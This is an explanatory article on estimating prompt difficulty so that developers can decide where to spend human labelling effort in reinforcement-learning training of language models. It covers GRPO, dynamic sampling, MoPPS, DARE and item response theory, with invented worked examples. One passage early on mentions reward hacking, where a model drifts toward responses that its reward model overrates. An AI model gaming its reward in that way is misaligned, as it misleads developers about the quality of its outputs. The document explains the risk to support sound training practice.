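# Estimating prompt difficulty to decide where human oversight effort goes in model training

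## Difficulty, raters and the cost of human labels

Prompt difficulty is how hard a prompt (a question or instruction to a language model) is, either for the model that answers it or for the people who judge the answer. AI developers estimate it to decide where to direct human attention, since training and testing a model takes far more prompts than people can label or check. Many of the methods come from psychometrics, the study of educational and psychological tests, where examiners infer how hard a question is from who got it right.

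A human label is any verdict, comparison or reference answer that a person supplies or checks. Prices vary widely. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech detection in TikTok comments, a human label cost about 8 cents and a language model's label about a tenth of a cent. Recruiters advertise $400 an hour for attorneys to teach and grade models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Mercor, which finds such experts for AI labs, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026 and pays about two thirds of its revenue to its contractors, according to 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by The Information.

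### Where people come into training

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next word across a very large body of text. This gives it knowledge and fluency but doesn't make it reliably helpful or safe. Developers next fine-tune it on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good responses that people wrote. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that demonstrations are slow and expensive to write, and that there is rarely one correct response when it comes to qualities such as tone or harmlessness. People often find it much easier to pick the better of two responses than to write an ideal one.

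Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on those comparisons. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes the procedure in four steps. Raters rank several responses according to some criterion. If more than one rater ranked the same responses, the developer combines their rankings, for instance by majority vote. A separate reward model learns from the rankings to score any response, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually relate scores to raters' choices with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B is 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))), where r is the score. This probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when A's score is higher by 1.

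Raters never see most of the responses that the reward model scores. This saves labour but risks what Liu and colleagues call reward hacking, in which the language model drifts toward responses that the reward model overrates. Training can therefore magnify an error in the reward model.

Developers don't need a reward model for problems with checkable answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model generates a group of complete responses, or rollouts, to one prompt, and a program compares each final answer with a reference answer or runs the model's code against tests. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular training method for RLVR, subtracts the group's average score from each rollout's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation (Wang, Lu and colleagues, *When Self-Belief Misleads*, 2026). If correct rollouts score 1, wrong ones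 score 0, and two of eight are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct rollout then gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, so training makes the two correct rollouts more likely and the six wrong ones less likely. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt in that round.

*RLBFF* (2025) describes RLHF and RLVR as the two main forms of reinforcement learning after pretraining. RLHF relies on human preferences, which can cover almost any quality of a response but usually come without explicit criteria. RLVR relies on automatic checks, which are precise but test only correctness. Liu and colleagues treat the two as complementary, since a program that verifies a sum cannot judge whether a response is tactful.

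RLVR also needs people, because somebody has to supply the reference answers. A developer who can't afford them may fall back on pseudo-labels, answers treated as correct without human checking, such as the answer that most of the model's own rollouts reached. When Wang and colleagues trained three models this way on mathematics, performance rose, then fell sharply as training reinforced the models' own mistakes.

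Another substitute is an AI judge, a model that does a rater's job. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) used AI judges to score the rollouts during training and kept its most trusted judges for the final evaluation because they cost too much to run throughout. Someone still has to check how well an AI judge works. Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026), in *Gavel*, spent 160 hours of human effort on annotations for checking automatic evaluators of legal summaries.

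Testing a finished model can cost even more. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals compare models' work with human experts' work on 220 tasks from 44 occupations. They collected nine comparisons per task for each model, and a comparison took over an hour on average. If graders made each comparison separately, that is roughly 2,000 expert hours per model. Comparisons can be much cheaper when they come from ordinary chatbot users rather than the full-time raters that large AI companies employ. *Users as Annotators* (2025) studies the choices these users make when shown two answers side by side.

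### Hard to solve, hard to judge, worth labelling

A prompt can be "hard" because the model seldom solves it or because people struggle to judge the responses. Neither kind of difficulty is enough to show whether a human label for the prompt is worth its cost.

How hard a prompt is to solve depends on the model as well as the prompt. The simplest measure is the pass rate, the share of a model's rollouts on the prompt that are correct. Difficulty of judging depends on the response and the rater. It can be measured by how long the rater takes to reach a verdict and how often the rater is wrong, or by how often raters disagree when there is no agreed correct verdict.

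Tasks that are hard to solve are often hard to verify. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found a strong correlation, across tasks, between how accurately models solve problems and how accurately they verify solutions. But some tasks were much easier to verify than to solve. Solving a Sudoku takes search, while checking a finished grid only requires reading its rows, columns and boxes. Checking a matrix product offers no such shortcut. Verifying can also be harder than solving, as *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) argues. Anyone can draw two networks with obviously different structures, but deciding whether two arbitrary large networks differ in structure may be hard. *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (2025), a survey, lists creative writing and healthcare among the fields where challenging tasks are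 easy to pose but answers are hard to verify.

Even within mathematics, the effort of grading depends heavily on the form of the answer. A program can check a short final answer by matching text, but models sometimes reach the correct answer through faulty reasoning, which this check misses. For proofs and other open-ended solutions, *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) needed more than 500 hours of human labour to grade 200 model responses step by step, or about two and a half hours each, including several rounds of review.

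A task that is easier to solve can be harder to judge. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) studied AI judges of web agents, which are models that carry out tasks in a browser. The judges wrongly accepted 12.4% of failures on tasks that no other agent had solved, and 23–26% on tasks that at least one other agent had solved. Failures on solvable tasks may look more like successes, though part of the gap comes from the mix of tasks. Human experts weren't a perfect standard either, agreeing on 89.3% of the runs that two of them graded.

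Agreement falls further when the criteria are looser. GDPval's experts agreed with one another on 71% of comparisons, and its automatic grader agreed with them on 66%. *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (2025) asked experts which of two cartoon captions was funnier. Two experts agreed 77% of the time when the captions were far apart in an existing ranking and 68% when they were closer.

Rating time varies just as widely. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), raters took 419 seconds to compare two long responses and still agreed only moderately. The time depends partly on how the work is presented to the rater. In *Attributable by Construction* (2026), the median time to check one claim against its cited evidence was 27, 13 or 8 seconds, depending on what the system cited. Tools can also improve accuracy. In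 *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people without AI tools agreed with carefully verified preference labels 81% of the time on objective tasks, while AI annotation under human guidance agreed 87% of the time.

The value of a label depends on what the developer would have used instead. For RLVR, Wang and colleagues define it as the distance between the GRPO values produced by the true answer and those produced by the pseudo-label. If the pseudo-label was already right, the distance is zero and paying for the true label added nothing, however hard the problem. In measurement, the equivalent is how much the label would change the estimate of the model's ability or make it more certain.

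Prompts that are poor candidates for labelling can still be useful for training. *Smart Picks in the Dark* (2026) collected human labels for 29.3% of prompts, those on which the model was uncertain or likely to err. Training on those prompts alone scored 47.6%. Adding the remaining prompts without human labels raised the score to 48.9%, compared with 49.2% when every prompt had a human label.

### Four invented prompts

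The example below and its numbers are invented. A developer has 100 prompts of each of four kinds: an easy sum, a competition geometry problem with a short numerical answer, a request to summarise a long contract, and a request for a joke. The word "correct" applies only loosely to the last two. Here it means a summary that a careful panel of lawyers would accept, or a joke that most of the intended audience would find funny.

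For the sum and the geometry problem, a human label is a reference answer, and the cheap substitute is the model's majority answer. For the contract and the joke, a human label is one rater's choice between two responses, and the substitute is an AI judge's choice. An error in the joke row means picking the joke that most of the audience likes less.

| Prompt | Pass rate | Error rate, human label | Error rate, cheap substitute | Minutes per human label | Net errors removed per label | Net errors removed per hour |
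|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy sum | 99% | 1% | 0% | 1 | −0.01 | −0.6 |
| Geometry problem | 20% | 5% | 65% | 20 | 0.60 | 1.8 |
| Contract summary | 5% | 15% | 25% | 90 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Joke | 10% | 40% | 41% | 1 | 0.01 | 0.6 |

The developer has 28 hours of human time and spends it on the prompts with the lowest pass rates, which are the contracts. Labeling all 100 contracts would take 150 hours, so the budget runs out after 18. Those 18 labels remove about two errors, and no time is left to answer any of the geometry problems.

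If the developer instead draws prompts at random, the average label takes 28 minutes, so the budget covers about 60 prompts, 15 of each kind, and labeling them removes ten or eleven errors. Ranking by pass rate therefore does much worse than random selection, even though every pass rate in the table is exactly right. This is because the contracts are hard for the model, but lawyers are slow to judge them and only somewhat more accurate than the AI judge. Spending the whole budget on geometry would produce 84 reference answers and remove about 50 errors.

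Ranking prompts by how much raters disagree would not solve the problem. It would send labels to the jokes first, where it takes 100 labels to remove one error because one more person's taste is weak evidence of everyone else's. On the sums, a tired rater would introduce mistakes that the model hadn't made.

The count makes the strong assumption that all errors are equally harmful. A developer building a product for law firms might disagree, but one corrected contract verdict would have to be worth 27 corrected geometry answers for an hour spent on either task to be equally valuable. The table also omits that a geometry reference answer can score every later rollout on the same problem, whereas a lawyer's verdict covers only two summaries and affects others only through a reward model. However, if the aim is to measure how well the model summarises contracts, geometry answers don't help and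 the lawyers' hours are necessary.

A real developer has to estimate every column of the table, which the invented developer could read before spending anything. Some columns are hard to estimate. An exact pass rate requires the reference answer, which is what the developer is deciding whether to buy. Rater error can be detected only when several people judge the same responses or when a trusted answer exists for comparison. The value of a label depends most directly on the error rate of the cheap substitute, and establishing that rate takes a sample of human labels.

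Such estimates can become outdated as the model trains. A geometry problem that it solves one time in five this week may be routine next month. An AI judge's error rate can also shift, even if the judge stays the same, when a new version of the model starts making different mistakes.

The estimates also need to beat choosing prompts at random, which requires no setup. Wang and colleagues compared several ways of allocating a limited number of labels to problems where the pseudo-label was wrong. Training collapsed when they chose problems at random or by the pattern of the model's responses. The largest gain came from ranking problems by the true change in the learning signal, which can't be computed without the label, so they trained a classifier to predict it.

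## Estimating difficulty from one model's own attempts

The most direct way to measure a prompt's difficulty for a model is to have the model try it several times. If c of K attempts are correct, the estimated pass rate is c/K. The true pass rate, p, is the share the model would get right over unlimited attempts. Developers usually run only a handful, so the estimate can be far from p.

### The error in a pass rate

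The standard error of the estimate is √(p(1−p)/K). For a prompt that the model solves half the time, this is about 18 percentage points with 8 rollouts and 6 with 64. Halving the error takes four times as many rollouts.

The formula is useless when every rollout fails, because an estimate of zero gives an error of zero. A better approach is to find the highest p at which that many failures would still be plausible. The chance of K failures in a row is (1−p)^K. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/K). The bound is 45% with 0 correct of 5, 31% with 0 of 8, and 4.6% with 0 of 64. A developer who discards a prompt after five failures may therefore lose one that the model solves 40% of the time.

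A pass rate also depends on the conditions of the attempt, such as the randomness in the model's word choice and the maximum response length. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompt Difficulty Be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning*, tested a small model on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. When they raised the response limit from 8,192 tokens (word fragments) to 32,768, without retraining the model, its accuracy on the same problems rose from 18% to 28%.

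### Why GRPO needs mixed groups

For training, the number that matters first is how many rollouts in one group are correct. In symbols, the value that GRPO gives rollout i, called its advantage, is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r),

where r_i is its score. If scores are 1 or 0 and a share q of the group is correct, the mean is q and the standard deviation is √(q(1−q)). Each correct rollout therefore gets √((1−q)/q) and each wrong one gets −√(q/(1−q)). A single success among eight gets +2.65, and the seven failures get −0.38 each.

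The absolute values of the advantages in a group of G rollouts add up to 2G√(q(1−q)). This sum is largest when half the rollouts are correct, which is one reason many methods target prompts with pass rates near 50%. It is zero when the rollouts are all correct or all incorrect, because every score then equals the mean. Such a group contributes nothing to the update except, in some versions of GRPO, a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point.

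A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from such groups, but this is due more to GRPO than to the prompts. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) trains a model on lessons from its own past attempts, and the model still learns from some of the groups that GRPO has to discard.

The chance that a group of G rollouts is mixed, for a prompt with pass rate p, is 1 − p^G − (1−p)^G. With G = 8, this is 99% at a pass rate of 50%, 83% at 20%, 34% at 5% and 8% at 1%. The formula is symmetric, so the chance is also 34% at a pass rate of 95%. Larger groups are more likely to be mixed, and with 16 rollouts the chance at a 5% pass rate rises to 56%.

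### Paying for rollouts and discarding them

*DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, handles unmixed groups with dynamic sampling. It samples more prompts than it needs, generates a full group of rollouts for each, and discards every group that is all right or all wrong, repeating this until the batch is full. Without this filter, the useful part of each batch shrinks during training, because the model gets more and more prompts right on every attempt. Dynamic sampling raised the system's score on the 2024 AIME from 42 to 50. The developers added it last, after several other changes, so it might not add the same eight points on its own.

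The filter works only after the model has generated the rollouts, so at a pass rate of 5%, about two in three groups of eight rollouts are wasted. *DAPO* argues that training need not take longer overall, because a few very long responses tend to determine how long each step takes. In *Kalman Meets Curriculum* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026), however, training a 4-billion-parameter model took 2.31 million rollouts and 48 hours with dynamic sampling, compared with 296,000 rollouts and 17 hours with prompts chosen uniformly at random. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 50.8% with dynamic sampling and 47.9% without.

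A developer could instead keep trying the same prompt until it yields at least one success and one failure. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the expected number of rollouts as 1/(p(1−p)) − 1, where p is the pass rate. That is 3 rollouts at 50%, about 20 at 5% and about 100 at 1%.

Methods differ in how they handle all-wrong groups. An all-wrong group of eight is only weak evidence that a prompt is too hard for the model, given the 31% bound above, and the model may also improve. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes SRPO, which drops all-correct prompts after each pass through the data but keeps all-wrong ones for later. *GDEPO* (2026) immediately retries an all-wrong prompt, up to a fixed number of rounds.

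*ReNCE* (2026), which uses a different training objective, also filters out easy prompts. It worked better when it kept only prompts with at least one success and at least half of the rollouts wrong. It also permanently removes prompts with an observed pass rate above 80%, so noise in a small sample can permanently remove a prompt whose true pass rate is lower. If a developer applied that rule to groups of eight rollouts, a prompt with a true pass rate of 60% would have an 11% chance of removal each time the model tried it.

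### MoPPS: a running estimate for each prompt

The waste in dynamic sampling would disappear if the developer could predict which groups will be mixed. Qu and colleagues' method, Model Predictive Prompt Selection (MoPPS), makes this prediction using a record of how the model did on each prompt earlier in training.

For each prompt it stores two numbers, α and β, which are roughly counts of past successes and failures. Both start at 1. Together they define a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 that represents what the record so far implies about the pass rate. Its mean is α/(α+β), and it narrows as the counts grow. Each training step then goes as follows:

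1. MoPPS picks a random set of candidate prompts.
2. For each candidate, it draws one random value from the prompt's Beta distribution and treats this as the predicted pass rate.
3. It selects the prompts whose predictions are closest to 50%.
4. The model generates k rollouts for each selected prompt (eight in the main experiments), a program scores them against the known answer, and the training algorithm updates the model.
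5. MoPPS updates α and β for the selected prompts.

The second step uses a random draw, a technique called Thompson sampling, so that a prompt with few past attempts sometimes gets a prediction near 50% and is tried again. Always using the mean would leave some prompts stuck with an unlucky first result.

If s of the k rollouts are correct, the update is

α ← λα + (1−λ)α₀ + s,
β ← λβ + (1−λ)β₀ + (k − s),

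where α₀ and β₀ are the starting values and λ sets how much of the old record survives. With λ = 1 every past rollout counts equally. With λ = 0.5 the weight of old evidence halves at each update.

Suppose a prompt starts at (1, 1), λ is 0.5, and the model gets two of eight rollouts right. The new values are α = 3 and β = 7, for a mean of 30%. Later, the model gets six of eight right, which gives α = 8 and β = 6, for a mean of 57%. Without discounting, both values would be 9 and the mean would be 50%, which probably underestimates the model's current success rate. The drawback of discounting is that older results soon count for little. With λ = 0.5 and eight rollouts at a time, α + β can never exceed 18, however often the model tries the prompt.

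Qu and colleagues used λ = 0.5 on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines three or four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, and λ = 1 on MATH, a set of 7,500 competition mathematics problems. On Countdown, λ = 0.5 gave better results than either forgetting nothing or remembering only the latest group. Aiming for a pass rate of 50% also gave better results than aiming for 30% or 70%.

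Training with MoPPS on Countdown was about 1.8 times faster than training with uniform sampling. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with MoPPS reached 74.5% accuracy on held-out puzzles, compared with 69.9% for uniform sampling and 75.0% for dynamic sampling. MoPPS and uniform sampling each used 246,000 rollouts, while dynamic sampling used 1.14 million. On MATH, MoPPS used about a quarter as many rollouts as dynamic sampling, and its accuracy was again within one percentage point of dynamic sampling's.

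### Where the running estimates go wrong

These are good results, but Countdown is a favourable case. The training set had 2,000 puzzles and each step used 256, so the model could get through the whole set in eight steps and its records stayed up to date. A pool of 40,300 problems would take 157 steps at the same batch size. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by largely the same team, reports results on a pool of that size. MoPPS beat uniform sampling by only about half a point on average (55.4% to 54.9% with one model and 65.9% to 65.5% with a larger one). The paper's remedy is a small predictive model that uses results on one problem to inform the estimates for similar ones. It gained 1.6 and 1.9 points over uniform sampling.

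Another weakness is that MoPPS discounts a prompt's record only when the model tries that prompt again. Between tries, the uncertainty in the estimate doesn't grow, even though the model keeps changing. After one group of eight failures, a prompt has α = 1 and β = 9, and a success rate drawn from that distribution exceeds 40% only about once in a hundred draws. The model may therefore learn to solve the prompt long before MoPPS selects it again.

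Zhu and colleagues address this with a Kalman filter, a standard way to track a quantity that changes between noisy measurements. They store each pass rate as a logit (the natural logarithm of the odds of success), with a variance P for its uncertainty. After every training step, P rises for all prompts in proportion to how far the model's parameters moved. When the model tries a prompt again, the estimate moves a fraction P/(P+R) of the way toward the new result, where R is the noise in that result. For eight rollouts at a pass rate near 50%, R is 0.5, so if P is also 0.5, the estimate moves halfway. Estimates for prompts that have gone untried for longer become steadily more uncertain, and the selection rule favours those prompts until they are tried again.

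On a small model, the filter's predictions missed the observed pass rates by about 15 percentage points on average, while MoPPS missed by about 40. Some of the MoPPS error is deliberate noise from its random draws.

It is less clear how much this reduces accuracy. On two of three models, Zhu and colleagues found MoPPS only 0.7 points behind dynamic sampling. On the third, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, it was 7.2 points behind, although Qu and colleagues had trained the same model on the same problems and found a gap of 0.2. The larger gap may be due more to differences in the two teams' settings than to MoPPS. The settings must have differed, because on the five benchmarks that both teams report, Zhu and colleagues' MoPPS-trained model averages 52.5%, which is below the 55.0% that Qu and colleagues measured before any training.

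### DARE and the estimators it tests

A developer can weight old rollouts by how likely the current model is to produce them compared with the model that generated them, rather than by their age. *DARE* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) stores each past rollout with the probability that the model gave it at the time. It then computes the probability that the current model gives the same response and weights the rollout by the ratio of the new probability to the old. The estimated pass rate is the weighted share of correct rollouts.

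For example, suppose the model got two of eight right, for a raw pass rate of 25%. If it is now twice as likely to write each of the two correct responses and two thirds as likely to write each of the six wrong ones, the weights total 4 for the correct responses and 4 for the wrong ones, so the estimate becomes 50%. The method needs no new rollouts, and calculating the probability of an existing response takes much less compute than generating another.

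The weights can become extreme because a response's probability is a product over all its tokens. Raising each token's probability by 0.2% multiplies the probability of a 1,000-token response by more than seven. Zhou and colleagues therefore cap the weights. When a few rollouts dominate the estimate, which happened for about 11% of prompts, they use the results for similar prompts instead.

They compared this estimator with several others while training a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model. Two of the alternatives don't need a reference answer. Prefix entropy measures how uncertain the model is at the start of a response. The model writes 64 tokens, and the score is the average spread of its next-token probabilities. In self-rating, the model is asked for its chance of solving the problem, and the score is the first number in its reply.

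The comparison used each method to pick prompts and then measured how far their real pass rates were from 50%.

| How prompts were chosen | Needs reference answers | Average distance from 50%, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| At random | No | 37.2 |
| Self-rating | No | 36.9 |
| Prefix entropy | No | 31.2 |
| Average of stored rollouts, uncorrected | Yes | 29.9 |
| MoPPS-style estimate | Yes | 28.4 |
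| Similarity to prompts just tried | Yes, for some prompts | 27.8 |
| DARE | Yes | 18.9 |
| Fresh rollouts from the current model | Yes | 16.9 |

The largest possible distance from a 50% pass rate is 50 points, so a random prompt is usually one that this model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. Even if a prompt's true pass rate were exactly 50%, the measured rate would be off by 14 points on average, because the check uses only eight rollouts. DARE is therefore close to the best one could expect.

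Self-rating was almost no better than chance, but this result comes from one small model, and a stronger one might rate itself more accurately. The entropy figure isn't a fair test of how well entropy can find prompts with pass rates near 50%, because the method as implemented favours the prompts with the highest entropy. A more serious problem with using entropy to measure difficulty is that easy and hard prompts can have the same high value. In most of the models and datasets that Zhou and colleagues show, entropy over the response is lowest for prompts of medium difficulty.

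Better estimates made training faster but hardly changed the model's final accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues used each method only to choose prompts, the model finished at 67.4% on a 500-problem test with random selection and at 69.8% with either the DARE estimator or self-rating, even though self-rating estimated difficulty poorly. The best methods beat random selection by only 12 problems. The complete DARE system reached 72.6%, but it also changes how the model trains on the prompts, for instance by generating extra rollouts for hard prompts and adding hints from earlier successes.

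### When nobody knows the answer

All the accurate methods in the table need reference answers, which matters more for human oversight than any difference between them. MoPPS, the Kalman filter and DARE all learn from rollouts that a program has already scored. *Dynamics-Predictive Sampling for Active RL Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), which tracks each prompt's progress with another statistical model, lists its reliance on correctness scores as a limitation. These methods save computing time by choosing well among prompts that already have reference answers, but a developer with 10,000 unanswered problems and money for 500 answers can't use them to decide which 500 to buy.

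The usual substitute is agreement among rollouts. The model tries the problem several times, and the developer records the share of rollouts that gave the most common answer. The problem seems easy if seven of eight rollouts agree and hard if all eight differ. This method requires answers that a program can compare, such as numbers. It doesn't work for summaries of a contract, because eight summaries will all differ in wording whether they are good or bad.

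Agreement works when mistakes are scattered, because then only the correct answer attracts many rollouts. It fails when the model makes the same mistake repeatedly. Here are three invented problems:

| Problem | Rollouts with the correct answer | Rollouts with the most common wrong answer | Agreement | Is the majority answer correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 5% | 20% | Yes, given enough rollouts |
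| B | 20% | 70% | 70% | No |
| C | 70% | 20% | 70% | Yes |

A and B are equally hard for the model, but agreement among rollouts makes B look much easier. For both B and C, 70% of rollouts give one answer, 20% give another and the rest are scattered, so without the reference answer, no statistic based only on answer frequencies can distinguish them. More rollouts don't help, because the majority answer to B is usually wrong with 8 rollouts and almost always wrong with 64.

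If the developer trains on the majority answer, GRPO rewards the common mistake in B and penalises the correct rollouts. Dynamic sampling usually keeps B, because a group of eight rollouts on it contains more than one answer about 94% of the time, which makes it look like a useful prompt of moderate difficulty. Errors like this caused the collapse that Wang and colleagues saw when they trained models on the models' own majority answers.

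If all eight rollouts give the same wrong answer, they all count as correct under the pseudo-label but would all count as wrong under a human label. Every GRPO advantage is zero in both cases, so the human label would not affect that round of training. It would, however, lower the observed pass rate on that problem from 100% to zero.

To find out how often the model is wrong when its attempts agree, the developer needs labels for some of the problems on which they agree. By the bound from the start of this section, if people check a random sample of 60 such problems and find no errors, the true error rate across all such problems could still be as high as 5%.

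## Calibrating difficulty across many models with item response theory

A problem's pass rate depends on the model, so two problems with the same pass rate can differ greatly in difficulty if different models tried them. Item response theory (IRT), a method from psychometrics, accounts for this by estimating the difficulty of every item (a prompt or test question) and the ability of every test-taker together, on one scale. AI researchers use it with language models as the test-takers.

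### The Rasch and two-parameter models

In the simplest version, the Rasch model, each test-taker has an ability θ, each item has a difficulty b, and

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b))).

A model's chance of success on an item depends only on the gap between the model's ability θ and the item's difficulty b. The chance is 50% when the two are equal, 73% when ability is higher by 1, and 88% when it is higher by 2. This is the Bradley-Terry curve that reward models use, with an item in place of the second response. The scale's unit is the logit, and one more logit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7 on every item.

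The ratio between two models' odds is therefore the same for every item. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Models* explains that, if the Rasch model fits the data, this property lets a developer compare two models on any subset of the items and calibrate the items (estimate their difficulties) from any sample of models.

The scale's zero is arbitrary, because adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves every gap, and so every prediction, unchanged. The analyst has to fix the zero by convention, usually by setting the average ability or the average difficulty to zero. As with degrees Celsius, only differences are meaningful, so a model with ability 2 isn't twice as able as one with ability 1. Analysts also can't directly compare difficulties from separate fits, because an item at b = 0 in a fit to weak models may be far easier than an item at b = 0 in a fit to strong ones.

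The Rasch model assumes that success rises equally sharply with ability on every item. The two-parameter model drops this assumption by giving each item a discrimination, a:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

With a discrimination of a = 2, the chance of success rises from 12% for a model one unit below the item's difficulty to 88% for a model one unit above, compared with a rise from 38% to 62% when a = 0.5. An item adds the most precision to the estimate of a model's ability when its discrimination is high and its difficulty is close to that ability. Statisticians measure this contribution as Fisher information. The scale's unit is now arbitrary as well, since doubling every θ and b while halving every a leaves every predicted probability the same. Analysts often fix the unit by setting the standard deviation of the abilities to 1.

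If an item's discrimination, a, is negative, stronger models do worse on it, often because the reference answer is wrong. *Item Response Theory for NLP*, a tutorial by Lalor, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), shows that negative discrimination picked out faulty items in a question-answering dataset. A developer can use this to shortlist reference answers for people to recheck.

### Two items with the same raw pass rate

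Suppose four invented models have tried some of four problems, with enough rollouts on each to make the pass rates exact:

| Model | Problem P | Problem Q | Problem X | Problem Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 12% | 38% | not tried |
| B | 73% | 27% | 62% | not tried |
| C | 88% | 50% | not tried | 38% |
| D | 95% | 73% | not tried | 62% |

X and Y both have a raw pass rate of 50%. The first step in finding their difficulties is to turn each pass rate p into a logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), which equals θ − b under the Rasch model. On P and Q, model A has logits of 0 and −2, B has +1 and −1, C has +2 and 0, and D has +3 and +1.

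Next, we set the average difficulty of P and Q to zero, which fixes the zero point of the scale. Each model's ability is then the average of its logits on those two problems, which gives −1 for A, 0 for B, 1 for C and 2 for D.

An item's difficulty is a model's ability minus its logit on the item. The difficulty of X is −1 − (−0.5) = −0.5 using model A and 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 using model B. The difficulty of Y is 1.5 using either model C or model D. Y is two logits harder than X, so any model's odds of success are about seven times higher on X than on Y.

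The fit also predicts pass rates for untested pairs of models and prompts. Model B's predicted pass rate on Y is 1 / (1 + exp(1.5)), or 18%.

All of this depends on P and Q, which all four models tried. Without them, the analyst could add any amount to the abilities of C and D and the same amount to the difficulty of Y without changing the fit. The estimates agree perfectly because the numbers were invented to follow the Rasch model. In real data, the results from models A and B would imply different difficulties for X, and the size of the difference would show how well the Rasch model fits.

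### Fitting a real table

Most real tables have one attempt per cell, scored 1 or 0, and neither score has a finite logit. Software instead searches for the abilities and item parameters that make the whole table most probable. If the answers are independent, the table's probability is the product of P(correct) for each success and 1 − P(correct) for each failure.

Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, start from rough values based on raw pass rates and then alternate between two steps. They first hold the items fixed and find the best ability for each model, then hold the abilities fixed and find the best difficulty and discrimination for each item. After each round, they shift and stretch the scale to restore its zero and unit, and they repeat the process until the values settle.

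A common alternative, marginal maximum likelihood, assumes that abilities follow a normal distribution and averages over it, so the item parameters can be estimated before any individual ability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) used this method to calibrate more than 5,000 questions on 192 language models.

Neither method has a best finite value of b for an item that every model solves or every model fails, because the fit keeps improving as b becomes more extreme. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) drops such items. Other analysts add a penalty that pulls extreme values toward zero, but the estimated difficulty of an unsolved problem then reflects the penalty more than the data. This is a limitation for a developer who wants to know which problems lie just beyond the current models.

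### What the fit adds to raw accuracy

When every model has tried every item, a Rasch fit ranks the models exactly as raw accuracy does, because the number of correct answers contains all the information about ability that the Rasch model can use. In a simulation by Lalor, Rodriguez and colleagues, ten test-takers answered 1,000 items of varying difficulty, some of them invalid, and raw accuracy put all ten in the right order.

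IRT improves on simple averages when some models have not attempted some items. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) reports that in simulations where systems attempted different items of uneven difficulty, IRT recovered the systems' true abilities and simple averages did not. The simulated data came from the two-parameter model itself, which favored IRT because its assumptions about how the answers arose were exactly right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, applies a similar idea to real scores, using whole benchmarks in place of items, and puts models that never took the same test on one scale. Estimated capability rose roughly in a straight line over time, although the method did not use dates.

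The two-parameter model can change the ranking even in a complete table. *Position* (2025), a paper on theories of AI capability, points out that two models with equal accuracy can get different ability estimates if their errors fall on items with different discrimination. In effect, the fit replaces the plain average with one that weights each item by its discrimination, *a*. An item gets a large weight because it separates the models in the sample, whether or not the skill it tests is important.

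### How language models strain the assumptions

The usual forms of both models assume that one number describes a test-taker's ability on all the items. A language model that is strong at mathematics and weak at coding breaks this assumption on a test that mixes the two. One number may not be enough even within a single subject. Takayama and Shimizu analysed MMLU, a 57-subject multiple-choice benchmark, and found that a single pattern accounted for 64% of the variation in models' answers in high school psychology but only 26% in abstract algebra.

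Responses must also be independent once ability is taken into account, so that success on one item doesn't change the odds of success on another. Questions that share a reading passage or a prompt template can violate this. For example, a model that misreads a passage may fail every question about it, and the fit then treats one misreading as several separate pieces of evidence.

The test-takers should also be independent, but language models often aren't. Developers fine-tune many models from the same base model, and these models are likely to fail on the same prompts. If 80 of 100 test-takers come from one base model, the fitted difficulties largely reflect which prompts are hard for that base model.

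Marginal maximum likelihood also assumes that abilities follow a normal distribution. But model abilities tend to cluster, for instance with many small open models at one level and a few frontier models well above them. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang et al., 2025) avoids this assumption by using a pair of neural networks to estimate abilities and item parameters.

### Too few test-takers

The most basic problem is having too few models. Even if every ability were known exactly, the standard error of b in a Rasch fit with N models and one attempt each would be at least 2/√N. That is 0.41 logits with 24 models, 0.20 with 100 and 0.06 with 1,000. At 0.41, the 95% interval is about 0.8 logits either way, so when the fit predicts a 50% pass rate, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 69%. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*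 estimated two parameters per item from 24 models' answers. It stabilized the estimates by adding prior assumptions about their likely range, but these don't supply the missing data.

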